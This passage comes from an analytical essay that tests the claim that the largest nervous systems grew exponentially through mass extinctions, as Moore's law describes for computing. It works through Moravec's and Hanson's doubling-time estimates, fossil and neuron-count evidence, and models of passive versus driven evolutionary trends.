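# Do nervous systems and computers grow exponentially through disruptions? The comparison of brain evolution with Moore's law

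## The claim and its parts

The comparison of brain evolution with Moore's law combines three claims. The first is that the largest nervous systems on Earth have grown exponentially since the Cambrian period, which began more than 500 million years ago. The second is that mass extinctions interrupted this growth but did not end it. The third is that computing hardware has followed the same pattern much faster. Strictly, Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. If the comparison is sound, Moore's law is a special case of a much older trend.

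The roboticist Hans Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, stated the claim most fully in two essays published in 2000. The longer one, *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, argues that new organisms and new products are as likely to be simpler than their predecessors as more complex. Simpler designs face many competitors, but the space beyond the most complex design is empty, and occasionally something slightly more complex than all its predecessors succeeds there. The upper limit of complexity therefore usually rises. Mass extinctions in biology and collapses of civilization in technology reverse this growth for a time, but it then resumes, "often faster than before".

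Moravec argues that recovery is faster because parts of the old system survive its collapse. Classical learning survived the fall of Rome in the Islamic world. When large animals die out, they leave smaller relatives with much of the same heritage, and simple mutations in the genes that regulate growth can quickly bring back size and complex adaptations. New combinations of old ideas then set off a burst of invention, as in the Renaissance, or among birds and mammals after the dinosaurs.

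The shorter essay, Moravec's *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), says that the maximum mass of a nervous system doubled about every 15 million years, from fractions of a microgram in the Cambrian to several kilograms now. It fell abruptly several times when catastrophes eliminated the largest animals. Moravec estimates that machines are growing more complex ten million times as fast.

Four separate claims sit inside this account:

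- (a) The largest nervous systems grew exponentially.
- (b) Extinctions did not end that growth.
- (c) Computing grew exponentially through disruptions of its own.
- (d) The growth of computing continues the growth of nervous systems.

Each claim could be false even if the others were true. Claim (a) would be false if the largest brains became larger, but not at a roughly constant rate. Claim (b) is trivially true in one sense, since animals with very large brains are alive today, after every mass extinction so far, but how the extinctions affected the rate of growth is still an open question. Claim (c) rests on machines whose dates and prices are known, so fossil evidence could not refute it.

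Claim (d) offers a theory connecting the two graphs, but the graphs alone cannot establish it, because any two exponential curves can be made to coincide by stretching the time axis of one. The inventor Ray Kurzweil asserts the claim outright in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, where he describes technological evolution as an outgrowth and a continuation of biological evolution. The economist Robin Hanson has a looser version, which the blog Marginal Revolution quoted in *The history of life, on a postcard?* (2004). He describes a sequence of growth modes, periods in which the leading quantity grows at a constant exponential rate: first the largest animal brains, then the wealth of human hunters, then that of farmers, then industry. A new mode seems to begin when the old one reaches a scale that makes it possible. Human culture, for example, could not begin until brains were large enough.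 In Hanson's version, one process enables the next, but the two need not share a mechanism.

### Exponential growth and how it looks on a graph

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage over equal periods of time. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double. Growth of 41 per cent a year, for instance, gives a doubling time of two years, because 1.41 times 1.41 is about 2.

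If the largest brain in a lineage weighs 1 gram and this maximum doubles every 15 million years, as in Moravec's estimate, its mass after $t$ million years is $2^{t/15}$ grams: 2 grams after 15 million years, 4 after 30, 8 after 45, and 1,024 after 150. The first doubling adds 1 gram and the tenth adds 512. On an ordinary graph, the curve looks flat at first and steep at the end, although the percentage growth rate never changes.

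A semi-log plot removes this illusion. Its time axis is ordinary, but each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same amount, as in 1, 10, 100, 1,000. Exponential growth becomes a straight line, which in this example rises tenfold about every 50 million years. The line bends upward if the doubling time shrinks and downward if it lengthens. Moravec's computing data bend upward. In *Power and Presence* (1998), he gives a doubling time for computer power that fell from two years to one within three decades, and he labels the curve "faster than exponential". His claim about computing is therefore stronger than (c) requires.

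Suppose an extinction removes the largest animals in the example, so that the biggest surviving brain weighs 64 grams instead of 1,024. The line on the plot drops by four doublings, or 60 million years of growth. If growth resumes at the old rate, the new line runs parallel to the old one and stays 60 million years behind it. If growth is faster only until the new line catches up, the extinction has no lasting effect. If growth stays faster, the new line remains steeper than the old one. Moravec's "often faster" fits both of the last two cases, but disasters would speed up evolution in the long run only if growth stayed faster.

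A weakness of the plot is that a series that rose in a few irregular jumps can look like a straight line, because there are only a dozen points spread over a very wide range. The vertical axis runs from a tenth of a microgram to five kilograms, almost eleven tenfold steps, so an error of a factor of two moves a point by less than 3 per cent of the height.

### Records and averages

Claim (a) concerns only the largest nervous systems, which can change quite differently from typical ones. For example, a group might start with ten species, nine with 1-gram brains and one with a 10-gram brain, for an average of 1.9 grams. If it later has a hundred species, ninety-nine with 1-gram brains and one with a 20-gram brain, the maximum has doubled but the average has fallen to about 1.2 grams. Moravec's argument about the crowded simple end predicts a pattern like this without requiring a general tendency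 for animals to become brainier.

A record series lists, for each date, the largest value that any species or machine has reached by then, so it never falls. Moravec's upper limit follows only the animals alive at the time and drops when the largest of them die out. The difference matters for claim (b) because even a devastating extinction appears in a record series only as a flat stretch, and a reader may too easily conclude that nothing was lost.

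Moravec compares the biggest nervous systems with the memory of "common big computers", which pairs a record in biology with something closer to the typical large machine in technology. The record and the typical machine can diverge widely, as they did in his own field. Between 1960 and 1990 the cost of a given amount of computing fell steadily, yet the computers that ran artificial intelligence programs stayed at about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second, the unit in which he compares computers with brains). Funding shrank, and laboratories moved from ten-million-dollar supercomputers to ten-thousand-dollar workstations, so, as Moravec explains, the whole gain went into making each machine cheaper.

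### What the graphs measure

The simplest measure of a nervous system is its mass. Neuron count is closer to measuring the parts that do the brain's work, but *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans* points out that neither the number nor the density of neurons can be measured in fossils. Researchers must therefore infer any neuron count for an extinct animal from living ones. Moravec, for example, assumes that the first amphibians had a few million neurons, as a salamander does.

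Bigger bodies also need bigger brains. *The Evolution of Encephalization* (Lefebvre, Reader and Boire, 2007) gives the usual explanation, which is that a larger animal needs more nerve cells to handle its additional skin, larger eyes and additional muscle. But brain size increases more slowly than body size. In an example from Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, a muskrat's body is 38 times as large as a mouse's, but its brain is only about eight times as large. Comparative biologists therefore use "encephalization" to mean brain size relative to what they expect for an animal's body size. Researchers who study human fossils also use the word for the absolute growth of the brain in our own lineage, so two papers on encephalization may be about different quantities.

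The encephalization quotient, or EQ, puts a number on the comparative sense. Harry Jerison, whose 1973 book *Evolution of the Brain and Intelligence* made the method standard, took the expected brain mass of a mammal to be a constant $k$ times its body mass to the power 2/3. With both masses in grams, $k$ is 0.12, and

$$\text{EQ} = \frac{\text{actual brain mass}}{0.12 \times (\text{body mass})^{2/3}}.$$

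For a person who weighs 64 kilograms, or 64,000 grams, the two-thirds power of body weight is 1,600, so the expected brain weight is 192 grams. The actual brain weighs about 1,400 grams, which gives an EQ of 7.3. *Modified formulas for calculation of encephalization* collects published values of 0.6 for a sheep, 1.2 for a dog, 2.3 for an Asian elephant, 2.2 to 2.5 for a chimpanzee and 7.3 to 7.7 for a human.

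The exponent may not be 0.67. *The impact of locomotion on the brain evolution of squirrels* obtained 0.57 for its sample after accounting for similarities that related species inherit from common ancestors. A low EQ also does not always mean that the brain evolved little. Gorillas have a large gut for digesting leaves, and Lefebvre and colleagues warn that the extra body mass may make gorillas' relative brain size look misleadingly small. This may help explain why a fox's published EQ of 1.6 falls within the gorilla's range of 1.4 to 1.7.

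Absolute brain size can also increase in a lineage while EQ stays the same or falls. If a body becomes eight times as heavy and the brain four times as heavy, EQ doesn't change, because 8 to the power 2/3 is 4. The largest brains could thus have grown for half a billion years only because bodies grew, and claim (a) would be true without any encephalization.

The difference between relative and absolute brain size matters when reading biologists who disagree about trends. Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, examined the evidence that EQ, a measure of relative brain size, rises with time and concluded that evolution does not converge on human-like intelligence. Rospars (2013), in *Trends in the evolution of life, brains and intelligence*, found reliable evidence of trends in overall brain size and in the number and size of the brain's components, and criticized an excessive stress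 on mere "complexity". Moravec's claim is about absolute size, so a flat EQ would not refute it, but would make it much less interesting as a claim about minds.

None of these quantities directly measures complexity or intelligence. Van Schaik, Song, Schuppli and colleagues (2023) note that brain size also increases with the amount of sensory information an animal processes and the precision of its movements. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* rejects the whole EQ approach, partly because EQ pools groups of animals that may not be comparable.

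Computing has two standard measures. The first is transistor count, the subject of Moore's law. Gordon Moore noted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised his forecast to every two years. This count doesn't apply to machines without chips, so longer series use the second measure, price-performance, which is the amount of computation a unit of money buys after adjustment for inflation. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005) expresses it as calculations per second per thousand dollars. Moravec's chart of 150 machines from 1900 to 1997 also plots power relative to cost, so mechanical calculators and microprocessors can be compared on one axis. The fossil record has no measure of price, so a graph that plots price-performance beside brain mass compares the efficiency of computers with the size of brains.

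### The two timescales

Most living animals, from insects to humans, descend from a wormlike ancestor with a nerve cord, which *Evolution of nervous systems* places 700 to 650 million years ago. Moravec begins later, with small worms early in the Cambrian, which he dates to more than 570 million years ago. Geologists now put the start of the Cambrian at about 539 million years ago. The correction amounts to two doublings out of more than thirty and hardly changes the slope. His next milestones are the first vertebrates about 470 million years ago, amphibians on land at 370 million, small mammals at 220 million, and the extinction of the large dinosaurs at 65 million (66 million on current dating), after which the early primates appeared.

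The human brain expanded only in the last small part of this record. In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, Gingerich (2022) combined fourteen studies and found that brain size increased substantially over roughly three million years, in four phases of stasis and change. At one doubling per 15 million years, it would have grown by about 15 per cent in that time. The actual increase was far larger. Lefebvre and colleagues put the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, at about 500 grams and that of *Homo erectus* at about 1,000.

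The computing record fits within one human lifetime. Moravec starts it around 1940, with electromechanical machines that stored a few hundred bits in telephone relays. Vacuum tubes replaced relays as switches, and transistors replaced tubes. Engineers first put several transistors on one piece of semiconductor at the end of the 1950s, and Moore's law applies only from that point. Chips now carry tens of billions of transistors, and the largest carry more than a hundred billion.

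## How fast the largest nervous systems grew

In 2000, Moravec published two growth rates for the largest nervous systems. His figures imply that the number of neurons doubled about every 20 million years, and he put the doubling time for mass at 15 million years. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) gives a doubling time of 34 million years.

Over the 539 million years since the start of the Cambrian, the difference between these rates amounts to a factor of about a million. A quantity that doubles every 15 million years doubles 36 times in that period, 20 more than the 16 doublings of a quantity that doubles every 34 million years.

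### Moravec's neuron series

Moravec assigned a neuron count to the leading animals at several dates, mostly by analogy with living ones such as the hagfish and the salamander. Several of his counts are vague, so the table uses 300 for "a few hundred", 3 million for "a few million" and 5 billion for "several billion".

A count that grows from $N_1$ to $N_2$ over $t$ million years doubles $\log_2(N_2/N_1)$ times, so its doubling time is $t/\log_2(N_2/N_1)$ million years. Growth from 300 to 100,000 neurons is a factor of 333, or 8.4 doublings. Over 100 million years, that averages one doubling every 12 million years.

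| Million years ago | Animals | Neurons | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 570 | Wormlike animals | 300 | – |
| 470 | First vertebrates | 100,000 | 12 million years |
| 370 | First amphibians | 3 million | 20 million years |
| 220 | Large dinosaurs | 5 billion | 14 million years |
| 65 | Last dinosaurs, then early primates | 5 billion | No growth |
| 30 | Apes | 20 billion | 18 million years |
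| 0 | Humans | 100 billion | 13 million years |

From the first row to the last, the count doubles 28.3 times in 570 million years, or about once every 20 million years. The guesses about wording hardly affect this doubling time. It is 19.7 million years if "a few hundred" means 200, and 21.3 million if it means 900.

The row for 65 million years ago stands out. Moravec wrote that the situation under the dinosaurs "changed only slowly", and he again gave several billion neurons for the early primates that followed them. By his figures, the largest nervous systems did not double once in about 155 million years, more than a quarter of the record. At the average rate, they would have grown about 200-fold in that time. Excluding this plateau, the doubling time over the other 415 million years is just under 15 million years.

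### Why mass grew faster than neuron number

Moravec's 15-million-year doubling time for mass covers the whole period, including the plateau. The shorter essay, on the website Edge, gives only a starting mass, a final mass and the rate. If "fractional micrograms" means a tenth of a microgram and "several kilograms" means five kilograms, mass grew by a factor of 50 billion, or 35.5 doublings, seven more than in the neuron series.

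Most of the seven doublings come from the amount of tissue per neuron. A worm with 300 neurons in a tenth of a microgram of tissue has a third of a nanogram per neuron. A human brain of 1,400 grams with 100 billion neurons has 14 nanograms per neuron, about 40 times as much, which accounts for more than five doublings. Large brains have more tissue per neuron because they need longer fibres and more supporting tissue, and often have larger cells. The other two doublings arise because the neuron series ends with humans, while the mass series reaches several kilograms, the weight of elephant and whale brains. Measuring growth by mass therefore overstates the growth in the number of neurons.

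### Hanson's 34 million years

Hanson was modelling the growth of the human economy and wanted a growth rate for the era before it. He found no direct series of maximum brain sizes, so he combined two rates, citing the palaeontologist Dale Russell's 1983 paper *Exponential evolution*. The mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size about every 50 million.

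Russell's 1983 paper treats the rise in relative brain size as exponential, although two years earlier he had drawn it with two slopes that met near the end of the Permian. Hanson's growth model extends the trend back to the Cambrian, but he had also cited Russell's paper for a narrower claim. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Fermi's Paradox, again*, he quoted his earlier statement that relative brain size had risen "somewhat steadily" in mammals and birds since the extinction of the dinosaurs.

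The combination works as follows. Brain mass $E$ depends on body mass $P$ and on relative brain size $k$:

$$E = k\,P^{2/3}, \qquad \log_2 E = \log_2 k + \tfrac{2}{3}\log_2 P.$$

The growth rates therefore add, with body mass counting for two-thirds of its own rate. In doublings per million years,

$$\frac{1}{50} + \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{70} = 0.0200 + 0.0095 = 0.0295,$$

and 1 divided by 0.0295 is 34 million years. About two-thirds of the growth comes from relative brain size and one-third from bigger bodies.

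The calculation assumes that the largest animal is also the most encephalized. It combines the record body mass with the record relative brain size, although different animals hold the two records. The blue whale is the heaviest animal, and *Gigantism and Its Implications for the History of Life* (Vermeij, 2016) gives its mass as 140,000 kilograms. Jerison's formula predicts a brain of 32 kilograms for a mammal of that mass. With a human EQ of 7.3, the whale's brain would weigh about 236 kilograms, whereas the largest real brains, those of sperm whales, weigh about 8 kilograms.

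Hanson's rate could still be right if this gap has always been about thirtyfold. But if one Cambrian animal held both records, there was no gap at the start. Real brains would then have doubled only eleven times, rather than his sixteen, and the true doubling time would be nearly 50 million years.

Fossils give no reason to expect the two records to coincide. Jerison's formula predicts a 24-kilogram brain for a mammal as heavy as *Argentinosaurus*, the 90,000-kilogram plant-eater that Vermeij lists as the largest land animal. The brain cavities of such dinosaurs held a few hundred millilitres at most. In *Digitized endocasts and brains*, Jerison, Early and colleagues (2025) measured endocasts, casts of the space inside the skull. A 16-million-year-old whale, *Aulophyseter*, had a brain cavity of 2,246 millilitres and an EQ of 0.45, while *Australopithecus africanus* had a brain cavity of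 440 millilitres and an EQ of 3.1.

### Did the largest bodies double every 70 million years?

The body-mass half of Hanson's sum is easier to test than the brain half, because bones and shells preserve evidence of body size far better than evidence of nervous tissue. Payne (2009) compiled the sizes of the largest known fossils from each period, partly because the maximum is much easier to establish than the average for all life.

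If maximum body mass had doubled every 70 million years, the largest animal today would be about 200 times as heavy as the largest at the start of the Cambrian. Since the largest animal today is the blue whale, the largest then would have weighed nearly 700 kilograms. The largest animals that Vermeij reports from the early Cambrian are anomalocarids, swimming predators related to the arthropods, which were one to perhaps two metres long and must have weighed far less. If the heaviest was 20 kilograms (a guess), maximum body mass has doubled about every 41 million years, and Hanson's doubling time for brains drops from 34 million years to about 27 million.

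The growth was also uneven. A University of Waikato blog quotes Payne's finding that maximum animal size has risen by only 1.5 orders of magnitude since the Ordovician, the period after the Cambrian. This is a factor of about 30, or five doublings at roughly 90 million years each. Most of the increase came early, when animals with complex bodies first appeared. On land, the maximum has fallen. The heaviest land mammal in Vermeij's list weighed 15,000 to 20,000 kilograms, less than a quarter as much as *Argentinosaurus*.

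According to Stanford News' *Animals tend to evolve toward larger sizes over time, Stanford study finds*, the mean size of marine animals has increased 150-fold in 542 million years. That is a doubling every 75 million years, which is close to 70 million, but it describes the average size of sea animals, not the maximum.

### Where the factor of a million comes from

Moravec's mass estimate and Hanson's estimate both end at the brains of today, so they differ only in how large nervous systems were when the Cambrian began. Halving a modern 5-kilogram brain 16 times, as Hanson's rate implies, leaves 76 milligrams. Moravec gives the mass of a goldfish brain as 0.1 grams, so by Hanson's rate a brain nearly as large as a goldfish's already existed at the start of the Cambrian. Moravec's estimate implies 36 halvings, which leave less than a tenth of a microgram, the nervous system of a tiny worm.

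Hanson's starting point is derived from two growth rates, and Moravec's comes from imagining a suitably simple animal, so neither comes from a fossil. The worm is a poor choice for a series of the largest nervous systems, at least once anomalocarids lived in the same seas. Nobody can count an anomalocarid's neurons, but a lobster, a living arthropod of comparable size, has about 100,000. If the series starts with that number 520 million years ago, it reaches 100 billion after 20 doublings instead of 28, and the doubling time lengthens from 20 to 26 million years. This change alone closes nearly half the gap between the doubling times implied by Moravec's neuron count and Hanson's rate.

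### Neuron counts in living animals

When Moravec wrote, most neuron counts for large brains were rough extrapolations from thin slices of tissue. In 2005 the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced a simpler method, which was to dissolve brain tissue into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei, stain the nuclei that belonged to neurons, and count a small sample under a microscope. Azevedo and colleagues (2009) used it to count an average of 86 billion neurons in human brains. Moravec's estimate of 100 billion is too high by only about a fifth of a doubling.

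His estimate for worms is also reasonable, since the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. His estimate for fish is less certain. He gives the first vertebrates about 100,000 neurons, as many as a zebrafish larva has, but an adult zebrafish a few centimetres long has about 10 million. Using the adult instead would raise his second point by more than six doublings, nearly as much as the whole growth he infers between the worms and the fish. A fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, is also close to his figure for the first vertebrates.

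The salamander is a questionable model for the first amphibians. Rospars cites 1993 work by Gerhard Roth and colleagues which concluded that the salamander nervous system became simpler as it evolved, so its ancestors may have had more complex brains. Large fish also lived in the seas of the time, and Vermeij lists one of 2.5 metres from the late Devonian. Our ancestors that first crawled onto land probably did not have the largest brains of their day.

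Some birds have many more neurons than their brain mass would suggest. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz et al., 2016) reports about 2.2 billion neurons in a raven's brain, which weighs only 14 grams, and about 3.1 billion in a macaw's. Parrots and songbirds have roughly twice as many neurons per gram of brain as primates do. These birds would rank far below a sheep or a cow by brain mass, but close to monkeys by number of neurons.

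*The elephant brain in numbers*, by Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2014), reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human figure, so a series of the largest nervous systems does not end with humans. About 98 per cent of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. Its cerebral cortex has 5.6 billion neurons, against about 16 billion in a human's. Anyone who thinks cortical neurons matter most will prefer to end the series with humans, but then it no longer tracks the largest nervous systems. Moravec's list follows only primates after the dinosaurs disappear.

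### The dispute over dinosaurs

The plateau in the series depends on dinosaurs having several billion neurons as early as 220 million years ago. That date, which is Moravec's, is doubtful because Vermeij places extreme gigantism among dinosaurs tens of millions of years later, in the 100 million years from the Late Jurassic to the end of the Cretaceous. If very large dinosaur brains appeared only then, the plateau is shorter and the growth before it is slower.

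Researchers dispute whether any dinosaur had that many neurons. Herculano-Houzel (2023), in *Theropod dinosaurs had primate-like numbers of telencephalic neurons*, estimated that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had about 3 billion, close to a baboon's count, in the telencephalon, the part of the brain that includes the cortex in mammals. She estimated each dinosaur's brain mass from the size of its brain cavity, then compared it with body mass to decide whether the animal resembled a warm-blooded bird or a cold-blooded reptile. *Tyrannosaurus* resembled a bird, so she calculated its neuron count from the relation between brain mass and neuron number in living birds.

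Caspar and colleagues (2024), in *How smart was T. rex?*, challenged several of these steps. A mammal's or bird's brain nearly fills its skull cavity, but a large crocodile's can fill less than half, so the size of a dinosaur's cavity may greatly overstate the size of its brain. The neuron count also depends on packing density, and reptiles have far fewer neurons per gram of brain than birds. Using revised skull measurements and models that accounted for evolutionary relationships, they obtained much lower neuron counts, a few hundred million if the tissue was packed as in living reptiles. They also doubted that neuron counts reliably indicate how intelligently an extinct animal behaved.

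The second set of assumptions is safer for the size of the brain, but density is the larger uncertainty.

The shape of the curve depends on which of the two estimates is used. If the last dinosaurs had 3 billion neurons, the largest neuron count doubled about every 30 million years from the first amphibians to them, and about every 14 million years from them to humans. If they had 300 million, the doubling times were about 46 million and 8 million years. With the lower count, Moravec's plateau disappears and growth accelerates sharply after the dinosaurs instead. Both estimates leave out the rest of the brain, so the true totals were somewhat higher.

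### Brain size and neocortex in fossil mammals

For mammals the evidence is better, because the brain fills most of the skull cavity. Jerison and colleagues scanned 172 endocasts and brains, 129 of them casts of fossils, covering 60 million years. Five of the fossils make a rising sequence:

- *Coryphodon*, a heavy plant-eater, 52 million years ago: 91 millilitres
- *Amynodon*, a relative of rhinoceroses, 46 million years ago: 181 millilitres
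- *Dorudon*, an early whale, 40 million years ago: 460 millilitres
- *Arsinoitherium*, a horned plant-eater, 33 million years ago: 927 millilitres
- *Aulophyseter*, a later whale, 16 million years ago: 2,246 millilitres

Volume doubles about every 8 million years along this sequence, roughly twice as fast as Moravec's estimate for mass. Selecting specimens with successively larger volumes makes the growth look smoother than it was, and a larger skull from any of these dates would change the rate. Still, the sequence contains no primates, so rapid growth after the dinosaurs was not confined to the human line. Horse brains also grew rapidly, from 24 millilitres in the Eocene *Hyracotherium* to 869 in an ice-age horse.

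The same fossils contradict Moravec's figure of "several billion" neurons for early primates. *Adapis*, a primate that lived 34 million years ago, had a brain cavity of about 8 millilitres. A marmoset's brain is that size and has a little over 600 million neurons. Moravec's figure is therefore several times too high even for *Adapis*, which lived some 30 million years after the date he gives.

Jerison and colleagues also measured the neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain. A groove called the rhinal fissure marks its lower edge and often shows on an endocast, so they could calculate the share of the brain's outer surface above the groove. The average share was about 20 per cent 60 million years ago and is 50 per cent now. In some primates, the share reached about 80 per cent within the last 10 million years. Brains therefore changed in composition as well as size, and neither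 mass nor a total neuron count measures composition.

The neocortex's share of the brain's surface cannot grow exponentially for long, because it cannot exceed 100 per cent. The share is 70 to 81 per cent in both chimpanzees and humans, although the human brain is about three times as large or more. Past a certain point, then, primate brains grew without this share increasing much.

The measurements are also noisy. Two casts of *Adapis parisiensis* gave 43 and 53 per cent, a difference equal to a third of the average rise over 60 million years, although the paper concludes that single specimens represent their species adequately. Jerison died while the paper was in review, and his co-authors kept his older statistical methods, which ignore how species are related. They could not find out how he had handled incomplete casts or trace all his sources for body mass, and they ask other researchers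 to reanalyse the data.

### How well an exponential fits

A straight line fitted to Moravec's seven points on a semi-log plot has a doubling time of 22 million years and accounts for 94 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of neuron number. That percentage means little over so wide a range, and the line's estimate for the dinosaurs of 220 million years ago is off by a factor of 34.

Exponential growth with one pause fits much better. A model in which the number of neurons doubles every 15 million years, except for a pause between 220 and 65 million years ago, accounts for 99.7 per cent of the variation and is within a factor of about 2.2 of every data point. But the dates of the pause come from the same data, and with only seven points, an extra adjustment like this would almost certainly improve the fit.

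If growth followed an S-curve, it would level off towards the present. Body size since the Ordovician fits this pattern reasonably well, as does the neocortex share in primates. Neuron number does not, because its growth in the last interval of Moravec's series is among the fastest.

Correcting the most doubtful points could give a series that runs from 100,000 neurons in a large Cambrian arthropod, through 3 million in the first amphibians and between 300 million and 3 billion in the last dinosaurs, to 257 billion in an elephant. The average doubling time would then be 24 million years, but no interval in the series has that doubling time. It is about 31 million years up to the first amphibians, between 30 and 46 million from then until the last dinosaurs, and between 7 and 10 million afterward, so the curve bends upward. Claim (a) still holds for the total amount of growth, but the evidence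 for a constant rate is weak.

The data points are not independent, so more fossils of the same kind would not settle the matter. The first fish, the first amphibians, the early primates, the apes and humans belong to one line of descent, and each inherited most of its nervous system from the one before. A better test would compare lineages whose brains grew larger independently, such as elephants, toothed whales, parrots and primates, to see whether they grew at similar rates. A list of record holders leaves out most of that information because it includes only one animal per date.

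## Whether larger brains were favoured or the range only widened

The maximum size of nervous systems could have increased even if evolution never favoured large brains. In a driven trend, most lineages tend to change in the same direction, for example because animals with larger brains usually outcompete their relatives. In a passive trend, brain size increases and decreases about equally often across lineages, and the maximum rises because lineages multiply and spread out from a small starting size.

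The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould explained passive trends with a drunkard who staggers at random beside a wall. He cannot pass through the wall, so the longer he staggers, the farther from it he is likely to be. Nervous systems have a similar wall, because no animal can have fewer than zero neurons. Their average size therefore rises even if larger ones are not favoured, so a rising average, like a rising maximum, does not prove a driven trend. Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, quote the biologist John Maynard Smith, who in 1970 called this the "obvious and uninteresting explanation" for the growth of complexity.

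Natural selection can still operate in a passive trend. If it enlarged brains in half of all lineages and shrank them in the other half, every change would have a cause, but the overall pattern would look like a random walk. Selection can favour something simpler, as when animals that live in dark caves lose their eyes. The two kinds of trend differ in whether increases outnumber or outweigh decreases across many lineages.

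### Moravec's argument from crowding

Moravec's explanation fits both kinds of trend. He assumes that newcomers are equally likely to be simpler or more complex, as at the start of a passive trend. But in his account, newcomers more complex than any existing design have a better chance of surviving because they enter empty space.

Whether the trend is passive or driven depends on how far down the scale this advantage reaches. If it helps only the few animals at the very top, brain size in nearly all lineages still changes without a consistent direction, and the trend is passive for animals as a whole. If there is less competition at every step up the scale, a slightly larger brain helps almost any lineage, and the trend is driven. The upper limit rises in both cases, so its rise cannot be used to tell them apart.

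Large animals, however, may be more likely to die out, because they have small populations and breed slowly. Yaeger and colleagues point out that simple models of these trends usually assume equal extinction rates at all sizes, which may distort the models' results.

### How fast a random walk can raise the record

A passive trend can produce exponential growth. Let $x$ be the natural logarithm of a lineage's size divided by the size of the first ancestor. Suppose that $x$ wanders up and down at random, with a variance of $\sigma^2$ per million years. After $t$ million years, the values of $x$ form a bell curve centred on zero with variance $\sigma^2 t$, and the share of lineages beyond a large value $x$ is roughly

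$$e^{-x^2/(2\sigma^2 t)}.$$

Suppose also that lineages multiply at a net rate $\lambda$, the rate at which new ones form minus the rate at which old ones die out. One lineage then becomes $e^{\lambda t}$ lineages, and the expected number beyond $x$ is

$$e^{\lambda t}\cdot e^{-x^2/(2\sigma^2 t)}.$$

The record lies near the point where this number falls to one. There the two exponents cancel, so $\lambda t = x^2/(2\sigma^2 t)$, and

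$$x_{\max} = t\,\sigma\sqrt{2\lambda}.$$

The logarithm of the record brain size is proportional to time, so the record grows exponentially. A single lineage strays from its starting point only in proportion to the square root of time. But lineages keep multiplying, so ever rarer runs of increases occur among them.

The growth slows if the number of lineages levels off. With a constant number $N$, the same reasoning gives

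$$x_{\max} = \sigma\sqrt{2t\ln N},$$

which rises with the square root of time. Half of all the doublings would then occur in the first quarter of the period.

As an illustration, suppose that one lineage became a million over 540 million years. This gives $\lambda = \ln(1{,}000{,}000)/540 = 0.0256$ per million years. Growth from 300 to 100 billion neurons, the span of Moravec's neuron series, raises the natural logarithm by 19.6. The required value is

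$$\sigma = \frac{19.6}{540\sqrt{2\times 0.0256}} \approx 0.16 \text{ per } \sqrt{\text{million years}}.$$

With this $\sigma$, a typical lineage grows or shrinks by about 17 per cent in a million years and ends within a factor of about 40 of its starting size. The lineage that grows most increases more than 300-million-fold. The required $\sigma$ depends little on the assumed number of lineages. It is 0.20 for ten thousand lineages and 0.15 for ten million. The formula leaves out a smaller correction, which would raise $\sigma$ from 0.16 to between 0.17 and 0.2.

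Comparative studies tend to report rates relative to a background rate, not values of $\sigma$, but the spread of brain sizes among living relatives gives a rough check on whether real brains change this fast. *Origin and Evolution of Large Brains in Toothed Whales* (Marino, McShea and Uhen, 2004) lists brain sizes for about thirty living species, from 220 millilitres in a small coastal dolphin to about 8,000 in the sperm whale. The natural logarithms of these sizes have a standard deviation of 0.81. Toothed whales arose about 34 million years ago, so $\sigma$ is about $0.81/\sqrt{34}$, or 0.14. The true value is probably higher, because species that share recent ancestors have had less time to diverge.

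These are brain sizes, so they are better compared with Moravec's series for mass, which requires a $\sigma$ of about 0.20. Whale brains have changed at nearly that rate, by an estimate that assumes no preference for size. One group of mammals cannot represent half a billion years of animal evolution, but the estimate removes one objection to a passive trend, that undirected change would be far too slow.

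Adding a general tendency to grow or shrink, at a rate $\mu$, changes the formula to

$$x_{\max} = t\,(\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\lambda}).$$

The record can therefore rise even when $\mu$ is negative and the typical brain is shrinking. If $\mu$ instead accounted for all the growth, typical animals would have gained as many doublings as the record holders, but insects and roundworms still have tiny nervous systems. A strong drive towards larger nervous systems across the whole animal kingdom is not credible, though a weaker drive, or one confined to certain groups, remains possible.

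The shape of the curve is harder to explain by a passive trend. With constant $\sigma$ and $\lambda$, such a trend gives a straight line on a semi-log plot, which bends downward if the number of lineages levels off. The corrected neuron series bends upward. A passive trend could produce this bend only if brains changed faster in recent groups or large-brained lineages multiplied faster, and neither follows from the random walk itself.

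### McShea's tests

In 1994 the palaeontologist Daniel McShea described three tests for telling driven trends from passive ones.

- **The minimum.** If most lineages tend to grow, the smallest animals should grow too. If the trend is passive, some lineages stay near the wall.
- **Ancestors and descendants.** Researchers reconstruct the sizes of ancestors on a family tree and count the increases and decreases. A clear majority of increases points to a driven trend.
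- **Subgroups far from the wall.** In a passive trend, the whole group has a long tail towards large sizes because the wall blocks the other side. A subgroup far from the wall should spread evenly in both directions. If it has the same long tail towards large sizes, the trend is probably driven.

The growth of nervous systems looks passive by the test of the minimum, since animals with a few hundred neurons are still common. Yaeger and colleagues question this test because evolution could favour growth in many lineages without eliminating small animals, if small animals do not compete with large ones. They also cite McShea's own warning that a weakly driven trend can be impossible to distinguish from a passive one. Failing to detect a driven trend is therefore weaker evidence against one when the sample is small.

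### Toothed whales and carnivorans

Marino and colleagues, including McShea, applied the ancestor–descendant test to whales. They combined scans of 66 fossil skulls with data from 144 modern specimens, covering 62 species and 47 million years. They found two large increases in encephalization. The first came with the origin of toothed whales, when the average EQ rose from about 0.5 to about 2. The second came by 15 million years ago with the group that includes dolphins and porpoises, whose average EQ reached about 3.5.

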